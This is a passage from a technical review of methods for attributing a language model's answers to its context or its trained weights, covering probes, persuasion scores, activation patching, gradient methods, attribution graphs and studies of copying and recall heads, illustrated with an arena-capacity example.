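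The probe also worked on other datasets without further training. For contextual answers, Brink and colleagues used SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs that contain the answers, and left out questions the model could answer without the paragraph. For parametric answers, they used WebQuestions, whose questions come without paragraphs. Accuracy was 92–99.6% on SQuAD and 95.5–99.6% on WebQuestions.

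A probe could do well on both datasets by detecting whether the prompt contains a paragraph. To rule this out, the researchers paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant paragraphs, and the probe still classified 92% of the answers as parametric. When the irrelevant paragraph happened to contain the answer, the probe's accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B fell to 72%, and a more complex probe's fell to 54%. These errors suggest that the probes respond partly to whether the answer appears in the context. However, the model might have taken the answer from the paragraph in some of these cases, and the probe would then have been right.

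### What a two-class probe can't show

Brink and colleagues excluded examples that could draw on both sources. This makes the labels cleaner, but the probe gets no training on the cases where attribution is hardest.

Suppose the vector h contains one signal that grows when the model copies and another that grows when it recalls. In training, only one of the two is ever strong, so a probe could succeed by subtracting one from the other, by looking only for copying, or by checking whether the name appears in the passage. All three strategies give the same labels on the training examples, but they can give different labels when the page and the weights both supply 9,100. A probe that subtracts the signals would also produce the same output when both are strong as when both are weak.

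Brink and colleagues applied their probe to SQuAD questions that the model could answer with or without the paragraph. It classified 87.1% of these answers as contextual. They conclude that models overwhelmingly use the context when either source would be enough. The result shows that the probe isn't merely detecting whether the weights hold the fact. But nobody knows which source the model used for these questions, and a probe that detected whether the paragraph contains the answer would also classify most of them as contextual.

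The probes are more useful for finding answers drawn from the wrong source. When the model had to answer from memory and the prompt contained an irrelevant paragraph, answers the probe classified as contextual had an error rate up to about 70% higher. When the model needed the paragraph, answers the probe classified as parametric had an error rate about 30% higher. The model still made many errors when it had apparently used the right source.

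### Measuring both kinds of knowledge at once

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, measure contextual and parametric knowledge separately, so that both can be high. They distinguish five ways in which the two can interact:

| Interaction | An example with the arena |
|---|---|
| Supportive | The page and the weights both supply 9,100, and the model answers "9,100" |
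| Complementary | The weights supply 8,400, the page reports 700 extra seats, and the model answers "9,100" |
| Conflicting | The weights supply 7,900, the page lists 9,100, and the model gives one of these figures |
| Irrelevant | The page is about parking, and the model answers from its weights |
| Suppressed | The page and the weights both supply 9,100, but the model gives another answer |

Earlier work by Minder and colleagues represented conflicts between the context and the model's weights with a single direction in the model's internal vectors. A vector's position along this direction shows which source the model favors. This works when the answer must come from one source or the other, but a single position can't record how much each contributes. When Islam and colleagues applied the method to the full range of interactions between the two sources, the positions for different interactions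 overlapped and their averages were close to zero.

They therefore looked for two directions, using Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model instructions to use only the context, only its own knowledge, or both. By swapping internal vectors between these runs, they found the layers where the instruction had the most effect. They then learned one direction that could move the model towards the context's answer, u_c, and another that could move it towards the remembered answer, u_p. For an internal vector h, the two measurements are

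c = |u_c · h| and p = |u_p · h|

To test whether the directions control the model's behavior, the researchers removed the explicit instruction and set the two values by hand. The model gave the same answer as it had with the instruction in 83–96% of cases, depending on the model, the dataset and the chosen values. This is good evidence that changing these values affects which knowledge the model uses, but weaker evidence that their ordinary sizes measure how much each source contributed.

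The answers aligned more with the context direction in conflicting cases and more with the parametric direction in supportive ones. By contrast, Brink and colleagues' probe classified most answers as contextual when either the context or the model's own knowledge would have sufficed. The datasets may explain the difference. Islam and colleagues' supportive examples came largely from questions that rely on common sense, while SQuAD's questions concern details in a paragraph. But the two methods might also give different results for the same answers, and there is no independent record of what the model used to check those results against.

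Islam and colleagues also followed the two values through longer explanations, where they divide each by the sum:

context share = c / (c + p)

parametric share = p / (c + p)

This loses some of what the extra direction added. The shares are 50% each whether c and p are both 3 or both 0.1, so strong support from two sources looks the same as weak support from both. Taking absolute values also gives a vector that points against a direction the same score as one that points along it.

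Islam and colleagues also require the two directions to be perpendicular, but acknowledge that the real ones might not be. If copying and recall share some internal features, the method has to assign the shared part to one direction or divide it between them. Dividing a joint effect between two documents raises the same difficulty.

### When the context and the weights disagree

Conflicts are easier to study because the answer shows which source the model followed. If the model learned 7,900, the page lists 9,100, and the answer is "9,100", the model followed the page. But the final answer is a crude measure, because a page can make a figure much more likely without making it the most likely.

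Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead measure the change in the probabilities of all possible answers. For a question q and a context c, the persuasion score is

ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with and without the context. It is 0 if the context changes nothing.

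Suppose that without documents the model gives "9,100" a probability of 0.8 and "8,400" a probability of 0.2. A page that lists 9,100 changes these to 0.95 and 0.05, while a page that lists 8,400 changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. Their persuasion scores are

0.95 log(0.95 / 0.8) + 0.05 log(0.05 / 0.2) ≈ 0.09

0.2 log(0.2 / 0.8) + 0.8 log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 0.83

The susceptibility score averages persuasion over the contexts that the model might receive:

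χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

A question's susceptibility is the mutual information between the context and the answer. It should be low when the model knows the answer well. If four pages in five list 9,100 and the rest list 8,400, the susceptibility is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.83, or about 0.24.

Du and colleagues tested these measures on six open-weight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 122 kinds of question, such as the capital of a country, and asked about both real and invented entities. Contexts that mentioned the entity were usually more persuasive than contexts that didn't. In a closer study of one model, entities that appeared more often in the training data were less susceptible to context.

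The persuasion score measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the model starts with an even split between 9,100 and 8,400, a page that raises either figure to 90% gets the same score. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by choosing a target answer and measuring how far the context moves the model towards it. In the simplest version, the score is the increase in the target's probability. The page that lists 9,100 scores 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 with 9,100 as the target, and the page that lists 8,400 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with 8,400 as the target. Another version can treat some wrong answers as closer than others, so a move from 8,400 to 9,000 counts as progress towards 9,100.

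In a test with Qwen-2.5 7B, Nguyen and colleagues added false statements about countries' official languages. Some statements made the false answer much more likely without making it the model's top answer. But when a page repeats the answer the model would give anyway, both persuasion measures are small, so they don't show whether the model used the page.

### Popularity, earlier answers and instructions

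How often a model follows a contradicting document also depends on how researchers create the conflict. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, by adding one false sentence to each prompt. In one condition, the model received only the false sentence and the question. In another, the conversation contained the model's answer before the false sentence appeared. In a smaller test with 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata instructed the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia views, and "popular" questions are the third whose subjects had the most.

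| Model | False sentence only: obscure / popular | After the model's own answer: obscure / popular | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 50.6 |

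When given only the false sentence, four of the models followed it almost every time, however popular the subject was. After the models had given their own answers, popularity clearly mattered for every model except Gemini. This partly agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that models are less susceptible to context about familiar entities, but shows that familiarity alone often gives little protection against a false document.

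Popularity is an imperfect measure of what a model knows. Without any document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so many of the apparent conflicts were between the false sentence and a wrong answer or a guess. In the condition with an earlier answer, about a quarter of DeepSeek's answers matched neither the false sentence nor the model's original answer, which partly explains its low percentages.

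Jeripity Venkata describes the condition in which the model has already answered as a competition between the document and the model's trained knowledge. But the earlier answer is also in the context, so the model could defend it without recalling the fact again. Another condition suggests that the form of the earlier answer matters. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the user's message merely reported the model's answer, but 84.0% of the time when the answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation. The weights were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference. The prompts also differed in wording, since only the version with a separate turn warned that a new source disagreed.

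Instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, they followed the false sentence nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it only 6–12% of the time, but Llama still did so 51% of the time and DeepSeek 71%. The instructions supplied neither answer but largely determined which one appeared, so an attribution that compared only the document with the weights would omit their effect.

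An investigator who suspects that the model learned a figure in training can create a conflict, for example by changing 9,100 to 9,200 on the fan page. If the answer changes to 9,200, someone who controls the page could control the figure, even though the model could have given 9,100 without the page. This doesn't show that the model copied 9,100 from the original page, because it may treat a page that matches what it learned differently from one that contradicts it. Brink and colleagues criticize conflict-based studies for this reason. But a company that wants to know what an attacker could do by editing the page may care more about the answer to the altered page than about where the original figure came from.

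## Following each source through the model's layers

Changing a document and rerunning the model shows whether an answer depends on that document, but not how. Anyone who has the model's weights can also inspect its intermediate vectors, and several methods use these vectors to follow a source's influence from layer to layer.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

An attention head's output at position i is a weighted sum over positions:

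o_i = Σ_j a_ij t_j

Here a_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, and the weights over all j add up to 1. The transformed value vector t_j is the residual stream vector at position j multiplied by two learned matrices. Kahardipraja et al. (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, use this form to isolate each head's contribution, since a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

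The residual stream is also a sum, and the logit of token w is the dot product of the vector at the final position with a vector u_w for that token. Multiplying out gives

z_w = u_w · e + Σ_l Σ_h Σ_j a_ij (u_w · t_j) + Σ_l u_w · m_l

where e is the embedding, m_l is the output of the feed-forward network in layer l, and i is the final position. Each head h in each layer l has its own weights and value vectors. (Transformers rescale the final vector before this step. The equation is exact if we treat the scaling factor as a constant and include it in u_w.)

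To compare two candidate answers, v and w, an investigator replaces u_w with u_w − u_v. Each term then measures how far one head, through one position, pushes the model from v towards w. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) calculates this difference for each head as a whole. Keeping the positions separate produces about two million attention terms for a 2,000-token context in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

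The attention weight alone is a poor substitute for the whole term, because a head can give a position a large weight and still add little to either answer if t_j has almost no component in the direction of u_w. Kahardipraja and colleagues note that heads often give heavy weight to the first token of the sequence, which obscures the weights of the other tokens.

### What the split leaves out

The equation assigns contributions to positions, but the vector at one position can combine information from several sources. For example, the vector at the fan page's "9,100" may already contain information from the company's instruction, and no term in the equation gives the instruction's share.

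The attention weights also depend on earlier computation. A head calculates a score for each pair of positions and applies softmax:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), where s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

The query q_i comes from the vector at position i, the key k_j comes from the vector at position j, and the query and key each have d entries. Any text that changed the vector at either position in an earlier layer can therefore change the weights. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of notes on how transformers work, draws the same distinction for heads. An earlier head can change where a later head attends, or supply content that the later head passes on.

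Induction heads show why this matters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as pairs of heads in different layers that work together to copy or complete patterns. Suppose the name "Halden Arena" appears twice in a text. At the first "Arena", the earlier head records that the preceding token was "Halden". When the model reaches the second "Halden", the later head uses that record to attend to the first "Arena" and copy it. The split assigns credit to the later head but almost none to the earlier one, although the copying would fail without the earlier head.

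A later head can also amplify what an earlier one has written. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head that moves a country's name to the final position, where the model predicts the capital. A second head mainly strengthens whichever answer is already strong there. The second head has its own term in the equation, but the size of that term depends on the first head.

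### When a page only moves the attention

In one of the earlier variants of the arena example, the trusted venue file lists 8,400 seats with the upper tier closed and 9,100 with it open. The untrusted fan page reports that the tier is now open. Treat each figure as one token, and suppose that a single head settles the answer. Each figure's position adds 5 logits to that figure, multiplied by the attention weight:

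| | Attention without the page | Attention with the page | Contribution to the lead of "9,100" without the page | Contribution with the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,400 in the venue file | 0.8 | 0.2 | −4 | −1 |
| 9,100 in the venue file | 0.2 | 0.8 | +1 | +4 |
| Fan page | | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | | | −3 | +3 |

When the attention weights are held at their observed values, the two positions in the trusted file receive +4 and −1, and the page receives 0. But removing the page changes the lead of "9,100" over the other candidate from 3 to −3, an effect of 6. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "9,100" falls from about 95% to about 5%.

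The head gives the page no attention, but the page could still affect the head if an earlier head had carried "the tier is open" from the page to the final position, where it became part of the query.

The 0 is correct for content, since both figures came from the file, but it doesn't measure how much the answer depended on the fan page. A company that accepted any answer attributed to trusted text in the split would accept this one, even though the fan page controlled it.

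Comparing the two runs term by term separates content from selection. For a given position, let a and t be the attention weight and the contribution per unit of attention with the page, and let a′ and t′ be the same quantities without it. Then

a t − a′ t′ = (a − a′) t′ + a′ (t − t′) + (a − a′)(t − t′)

The three terms measure the change in attention, the change in content and their joint effect. In the example t equals t′, so only the change in attention remains. It contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 at the position of 9,100 and −0.6 × −5 = 3 at the position of 8,400. If the fan page came before the file, the vectors at the file's positions could contain information from the page, and the joint term might not be 0.

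### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a component inside the model much as replacing a document tests a source. The investigator runs the model once with the fan page and once with an equally long page about parking, then repeats the fan-page run with one component's output replaced by its value from the parking run. If the lead of "9,100" shrinks, the component carried some of the difference between the pages.

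Components that don't depend on the replaced one keep their original values. Later layers normally recompute theirs, so the result includes the replaced component's indirect effects through those layers. An investigator can instead freeze the later components to isolate the direct effect on the logits.

In the worked example, patching in only the head's attention weights from the parking run moves the lead from 3 to −3, while patching in only its value vectors changes nothing. So patching can show that the page affected selection and not content. Similar tests on earlier components can trace the change in the query back to the page.

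The replacement can also go the other way, from the fan-page run into the parking run. This tests whether the component is sufficient to produce the answer, rather than necessary. If two heads each carry enough of the page's influence to produce the answer, replacing one in the fan-page run may change nothing, even though inserting one into the parking run may produce the whole answer.

Patching one component at a time doesn't measure joint effects. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) points out that components may not combine linearly, so a complete causal account of n components requires 2ⁿ runs. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 10³⁰⁸ runs.

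### Gradient approximations

Even single-component patching takes a separate run for each component. A gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each component changes, gives estimates for all of them in one backward pass. The estimate for a component H is

effect(H) ≈ (h − h′) · ∂L/∂H

where h is the component's value in the original run, h′ is its value in the comparison run, and L is the output measure, such as the lead of "9,100". The method holds the slope fixed at its value in the original run, as if the output changed along a straight line.

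The attention example shows how inaccurate this estimate can be. Let s be the attention score of 9,100 minus that of 8,400. With the page, s is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, and without it s is −1.39, a difference of about 2.77. If a is the attention weight on 9,100, the lead is 10a − 5, and its slope with respect to s is 10a(1 − a), which is 1.6 with the page present. The estimated effect is therefore 1.6 × 2.77 ≈ 4.4, but the actual effect is 6.

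If the page had moved the weight on 9,100 from 0.01 to 0.99, the true effect would be 9.8 and the estimate only 0.9. The estimate is worst when one weight is close to 1, because softmax is nearly flat there.

Integrated gradients, a more careful version, averages the slope over many points between the two runs, which here would recover the true effect. It still gives one score per component, so it divides any joint effect among the components. Arora and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, two of the axioms behind the Shapley value. Such methods may do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to small changes in its input.

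### Relevance propagation and information flow routes

Relevance propagation starts from the logit of the answer and works backwards, dividing it at each step among the inputs to that step. The division is simple for a sum, where an input that supplied 4 of 5 units gets four fifths of the credit. Non-linear steps need special rules. Kahardipraja and colleagues use AttnLRP, which has rules designed for transformers and needs one backward pass.

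The method approximates each non-linear step around the values it had in the actual run. How it credits joint effects depends on its rules. For instance, attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and a rule has to decide how much credit each factor gets. If each got half, the lead of 3 in the arena example would split into 1.5 for the file's value vectors and 1.5 for the attention weights. Some of the attention weights' share could then reach the fan page through the query, so the page might not get 0. The method would still be dividing the model's actual lead of 3, not measuring the change of 6 that removing the page causes.

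Relevance is negative when a component lowers the logit. Kahardipraja and colleagues keep only the positive scores because this separates different kinds of heads more clearly. An investigator studying suppression would also need the negative scores.

Information flow routes, a method that Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, also works backwards from the answer but follows only the important connections. It treats the vector at each position and layer as a node in a graph. Starting from the final node, it estimates how much each incoming vector contributes to the sum at that node, discards contributions below a threshold, and repeats this at the remaining nodes. The method needs only one ordinary run of the model.

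The method takes the attention weights as given and scores each incoming vector separately, so it does not score their joint effects. In the arena example, it could find a route from the fan page to the final position if the earlier head's addition was large enough. It would not show that this addition redirected a later head, and a small addition could fall below the threshold even if it changed the answer.

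### Attribution graphs of internal features

A single attention head or feed-forward network can do several jobs at once, so *Circuit Tracing* (2025) breaks the computation into smaller parts called features. It trains a transcoder, a network that uses these features to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. Most features are inactive on any given text. One might respond to mentions of a building's capacity. The transcoder replaces the feed-forward networks to form a replacement model, and an attribution graph records how strongly the parts of this replacement model affect each other on one prompt.

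*circuit-tracer*, a software package for making these graphs, computes the direct effect of each active feature and each input token on every other feature and on the output logits. The graphs also include error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Because input tokens are nodes, an investigator can follow paths from the fan page's tokens to the answer. The investigator can also use the software to set a feature to a chosen value and test whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

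The original graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which makes the interactions between features linear. They therefore show what moved between positions but, like the logit split, don't show why a head attended where it did.

A linear graph also represents joint effects awkwardly. Suppose a feature adds its inputs, subtracts a threshold of 1, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. If the fan page and the venue file each contribute 0.8, the feature's value is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The graph would show two connections of 0.8, but the connections alone don't show that removing either source would reduce the feature to 0.

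Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the attention problem by explaining attention patterns through features and adding this information to the graphs. The mathematics suits this approach. If the vector at position i is a sum of features f_m and the vector at position j is a sum of features g_n, the attention score is a sum over pairs:

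s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n (W_Q f_m) · (W_K g_n) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. In the arena example, one pair might consist of "the tier is open" at the final position, which came from the fan page, and "capacity with the tier open" at the position of 9,100 in the venue file. To move the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, such pairs would have to raise the score of 9,100 relative to that of 8,400 by 2.77. Each term belongs to a pair, so the joint effect stays visible until softmax turns the scores into weights.

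A graph can also predict the output well and still give the wrong explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders, the kind used in *Circuit Tracing*, on a small logical model whose true computation is known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step effects, which gave the right outputs but hid the real path. The usual training penalty on active features could encourage this. In preliminary tests on real language models, cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained separately for each layer sometimes implied very different explanations of the same behavior.

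### Learning which components matter

Matryoshka attribution trains a ranking instead of calculating each component's score separately. The aim is to order the components so that, for any k, keeping the top k and swapping out the rest preserves the original answer as well as possible. Like patching, it uses pairs of prompts. Each component H gets a mask value α between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

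α × (its output in the current run) + (1 − α) × (its output in the comparison run)

A component with α = 1 works normally, and one with α = 0 is fully patched. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a number k at random.
2. Set each component's mask value to σ(S_H + c), which lies between 0 and 1. Here S_H is the component's score, and c is whatever constant makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with these masks, and use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

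Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For k = 1 the mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For k = 2 they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with k, so the components for a small k are also among those for a larger one. (The name refers to nesting dolls.)

Because each step alters many components together, the scores can reflect how the components work in combination. But the result is still a single ranking, which can't show that two heads are interchangeable. Two such heads might appear next to each other or far apart in the ranking.

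Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its main measure starts from

faithfulness(k) = (L(top k) − L(none)) / (L(all) − L(none))

where L is the logit difference between the original answer and the comparison answer when only the listed components work normally. The benchmark takes the area under this curve as k goes from a tiny share of the components to all of them. Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

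Components that reproduced the full model's preference exactly would have a faithfulness of 1 at every set size, for an area of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the chosen components favor the original answer much more strongly than the full model does, rather than matching it, presumably because the ranking leaves out components that push against that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit. They add a second measure, which counts how often the reduced model still favors the original answer and gives more weight to small sets. On that measure, their method did better than integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component.

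The ranking describes a whole set of prompt pairs, so it identifies components that matter for a task, not the source of one answer. But if the two prompts in each pair differ only in the untrusted page's content, the highest-ranked components should be those that carry the page's influence.

### Copying and recall in attention heads

Researchers have used these methods to look for the parts of a model that favor the context over knowledge stored in its weights. Early experiments used small models and simple conflicts. In one prompt, Yu and colleagues told Pythia-1.4B that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They called attention heads that favored "Warsaw" memory heads and those that favored "London" in-context heads.

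They then multiplied the value vectors of one memory head by −0.7. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that followed memory fell from 43% to 4%. This shows that the head can control the answer, but a negative multiplier makes the head suppress what it would normally promote, which goes further than removing its contribution. Strengthening the same head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%.

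The head was also specialized. Its weights mainly promoted geographical words, and the same adjustment failed on CounterFact, a dataset covering many kinds of fact.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on prompts based on the CounterFact dataset. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favored the false answer in the prompt 96% of the time. Two of its attention heads accounted for about 70% of the contributions from heads that favored the true answer.

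Those two heads attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than promoting "Apple". In attribution by position, the false statement's position therefore adds to the true answer's lead. An investigator who read that as support would mistake the untrusted sentence for evidence of the fact it contradicts.

Ortu and colleagues also multiplied the attention from the final position to the false word by five in these two heads. The share of true answers in GPT-2 rose from 4% to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to about 50%. The researchers changed the attention weights after softmax, so they no longer added up to 1, which never happens in the ordinary model.

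These heads apparently suppress copying in general rather than detect falsehoods. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of the results. They also tested this by putting the true answer in the first sentence instead of the false one. Strengthening the heads made both models less likely to give the true answer, and with a multiplier of ten, each gave it less than 70% of the time.

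The extra true answers also don't necessarily come from memory. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as when the prompt asks who makes the "Apple A5". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the others. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that Pythia recalled more of its answers from memory.

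Campregher and colleagues also found that some heads in Pythia-6.9B favored the context for one kind of answer and memory for another. Two of these heads had average effects close to zero over the dataset, although at least one had large effects on individual prompts. A label such as "memory head" therefore describes a head's average effect over a dataset and may be wrong for a particular answer.

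Kahardipraja and colleagues studied the larger instruction-following models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2 9B. They measured each head's relevance when the model repeated a false answer from a document and when it gave the correct answer without a document. They then subtracted the head's average relevance in the second setting from its average in the first. The difference is high for heads that rely on the context and low for those that rely on the weights. They called the 100 highest-scoring heads "in-context heads" and the 100 lowest "parametric heads".

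Removing 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered Llama's score by 14–64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads had almost no effect. The groups were not fully separate. Removing in-context heads also hurt answers given without a document, probably because some of these heads process the question.

The researchers therefore divided the in-context heads further. Task heads carry information about what the question asks, and retrieval heads copy words from the context. This is close to the distinction between selection and content. To test the task heads, the researchers recorded their outputs on a prompt with a question and inserted them while the model continued another person's biography, with no question in the prompt. To test the retrieval heads, they hid a poem's title in a biography and increased the heads' attention to it. The table gives the average share of the expected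 answer that appeared in the response, as a percentage, with the result for random heads in brackets:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task heads | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Retrieval heads | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

A similar test of the parametric heads transferred a fact about one person into an answer about another. It worked less often, scoring 44% for Mistral and 35% for Gemma, compared with 13% and 7% for random heads.

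Other work also divides attention heads by function. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models and compared induction heads with heads that represent a task. Kahardipraja and colleagues report that the study found the two kinds to be distinct and the task heads to contribute more to learning from examples in a prompt. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a form of logit attribution to separate heads that recognize a task from heads that learn it from the examples.

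Retrieval heads can also locate copied text. When a model repeated a false answer from a document, these heads attended most to the correct position in 84–97% of cases, depending on the model. Relevance propagation found the correct position in 96–99%. Both methods locate copied content well, but they don't show which text caused the heads to attend there.

Attention heads are also only part of the mechanism. Sun and colleagues (2025), as described by Jeripity Venkata, found that a model can fail to use its context because some heads attend to the right text but don't retain it, or because some feed-forward networks overwrite it with knowledge stored in the model's weights. Attention to the fan page is therefore not enough to show that the page's figure reached the answer.

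### Backup components

Removing a component can also make another one take over its role. In 2022, Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues disabled the attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally copied a name into the answer. Backup heads, which had contributed little before, then began to copy it.

Suppose a main head adds 4 logits to the lead of "9,100". A backup head adds nothing while the main head works but adds 3 if it stops. The lead from these two heads is then:

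| Working heads | Lead |
|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| Main only | 4 |
| Backup only | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing the main head lowers the lead by only 1, and removing the backup has no effect. Removing both lowers it by 4. The interaction term is 4 − 4 − 3 + 0 = −3, so testing each head separately would miss most of what the pair does. Ortu and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the two copy-suppressing heads together, which reduced GPT-2's share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

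This resembles the example of the two rock-throwers, in which Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed, and the solution is similar. An investigator can remove the main head while holding the backup at its value in the original run, which is 0. The lead then falls by the full 4, which shows that the main head supplied it. To find out whether the model would still have given the answer without the main head, the investigator should let the backup respond and use the smaller effect of 1.

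How far the answer can be trusted depends on where the backup head gets its information. If the venue file also lists 9,100 and the backup head copies from it, the model would give the same answer without the fan page. If both heads copy from the fan page, blocking one route may change almost nothing, even though the answer depends entirely on that page. A small effect from blocking a single route is therefore never enough to show that an untrusted source had no influence. Replacing the page in the prompt affects every route at once, so it is safer to test the page that way first and then look for the route.

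## Measuring influence with small changes to the input

The gradients used to estimate the effects of internal components can also estimate how much the input text influences the output. But they measure the effects of very small changes, while an investigator usually wants to know what the model would do if the fan page were removed.

### Gradients of the output

Tokens can't change gradually, so this method considers small changes to their embeddings. Let x_t be the embedding of token t, and let f be a measure of the output, such as the logit of "9". The gradient g_t contains the rate of change of f with respect to each entry of x_t. One common score is the length of g_t, which is the rate at which f changes when x_t moves in the direction that increases f fastest.

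Another score, input × gradient, multiplies each entry of the embedding by its rate of change. Adding up the products estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero:

f(x) − f(x with x_t = 0) ≈ x_t · g_t

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as local and first-order, which means that it treats f as a straight line.

As with attention weights, the estimate can be far off where softmax is nearly flat. Suppose an investigator fades in the fan page, starting from a blank one, and the log-odds of "9" over "8" rise steadily from −5 to 5. Going by the gradient when the page is fully present, removing the page should lower the probability of "9" by 7 percentage points, but it actually lowers it by almost 99.

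Measuring log-odds instead of probability solves the problem in this example, but log-odds can also level off inside a real network. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an early neural language model that predicted "than" after "more". The gradient gave "more" a slightly negative score because the output had become almost flat.

### Integrated gradients

To score the input, integrated gradients follows a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. For entry i, the score is

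IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method satisfies completeness. In the example with the blank page, the page would get the full 0.99. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points along the path are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

The result depends on the baseline, and how to choose one is still an open question. For text, an investigator might compare the input with vectors of zeros or with the embeddings of an equally long page about parking. The points along the path are mixtures of embeddings that usually don't correspond to any text the model could receive.

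*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients and justified the method with axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. The method still divides joint effects among the inputs, and the 2017 paper acknowledges that it doesn't address interactions between them.

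In experiments, integrated gradients doesn't always beat the simpler input × gradient score. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking input tokens, and integrated gradients did better on all three datasets. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros in six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, then summarized the drop in log-probability, where a larger drop is better. On a test of long passages with Gemma-3 1B, the summary figure was 1.56 for input × gradient and 0.69 for integrated gradients. With Gemma-3 4B on translation, integrated gradients did better, at 1.34 to 1.17.

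### From one token to the whole distribution

All these scores measure influence on a single number, such as one token's logit. A source can also change the probabilities of many possible next tokens, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that change as a whole. However, its gradient is always zero at the actual input, because the divergence is 0 when nothing changes and can't be negative. Measuring influence on the whole distribution therefore requires the divergence's curvature (its second derivatives).

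Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues show that this curvature can be computed from only first derivatives of the network. They score each token by its effect on the model's final vector along the direction that changes the distribution most. This score, or a related one based on the model's confidence, significantly outperformed the best established gradient method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

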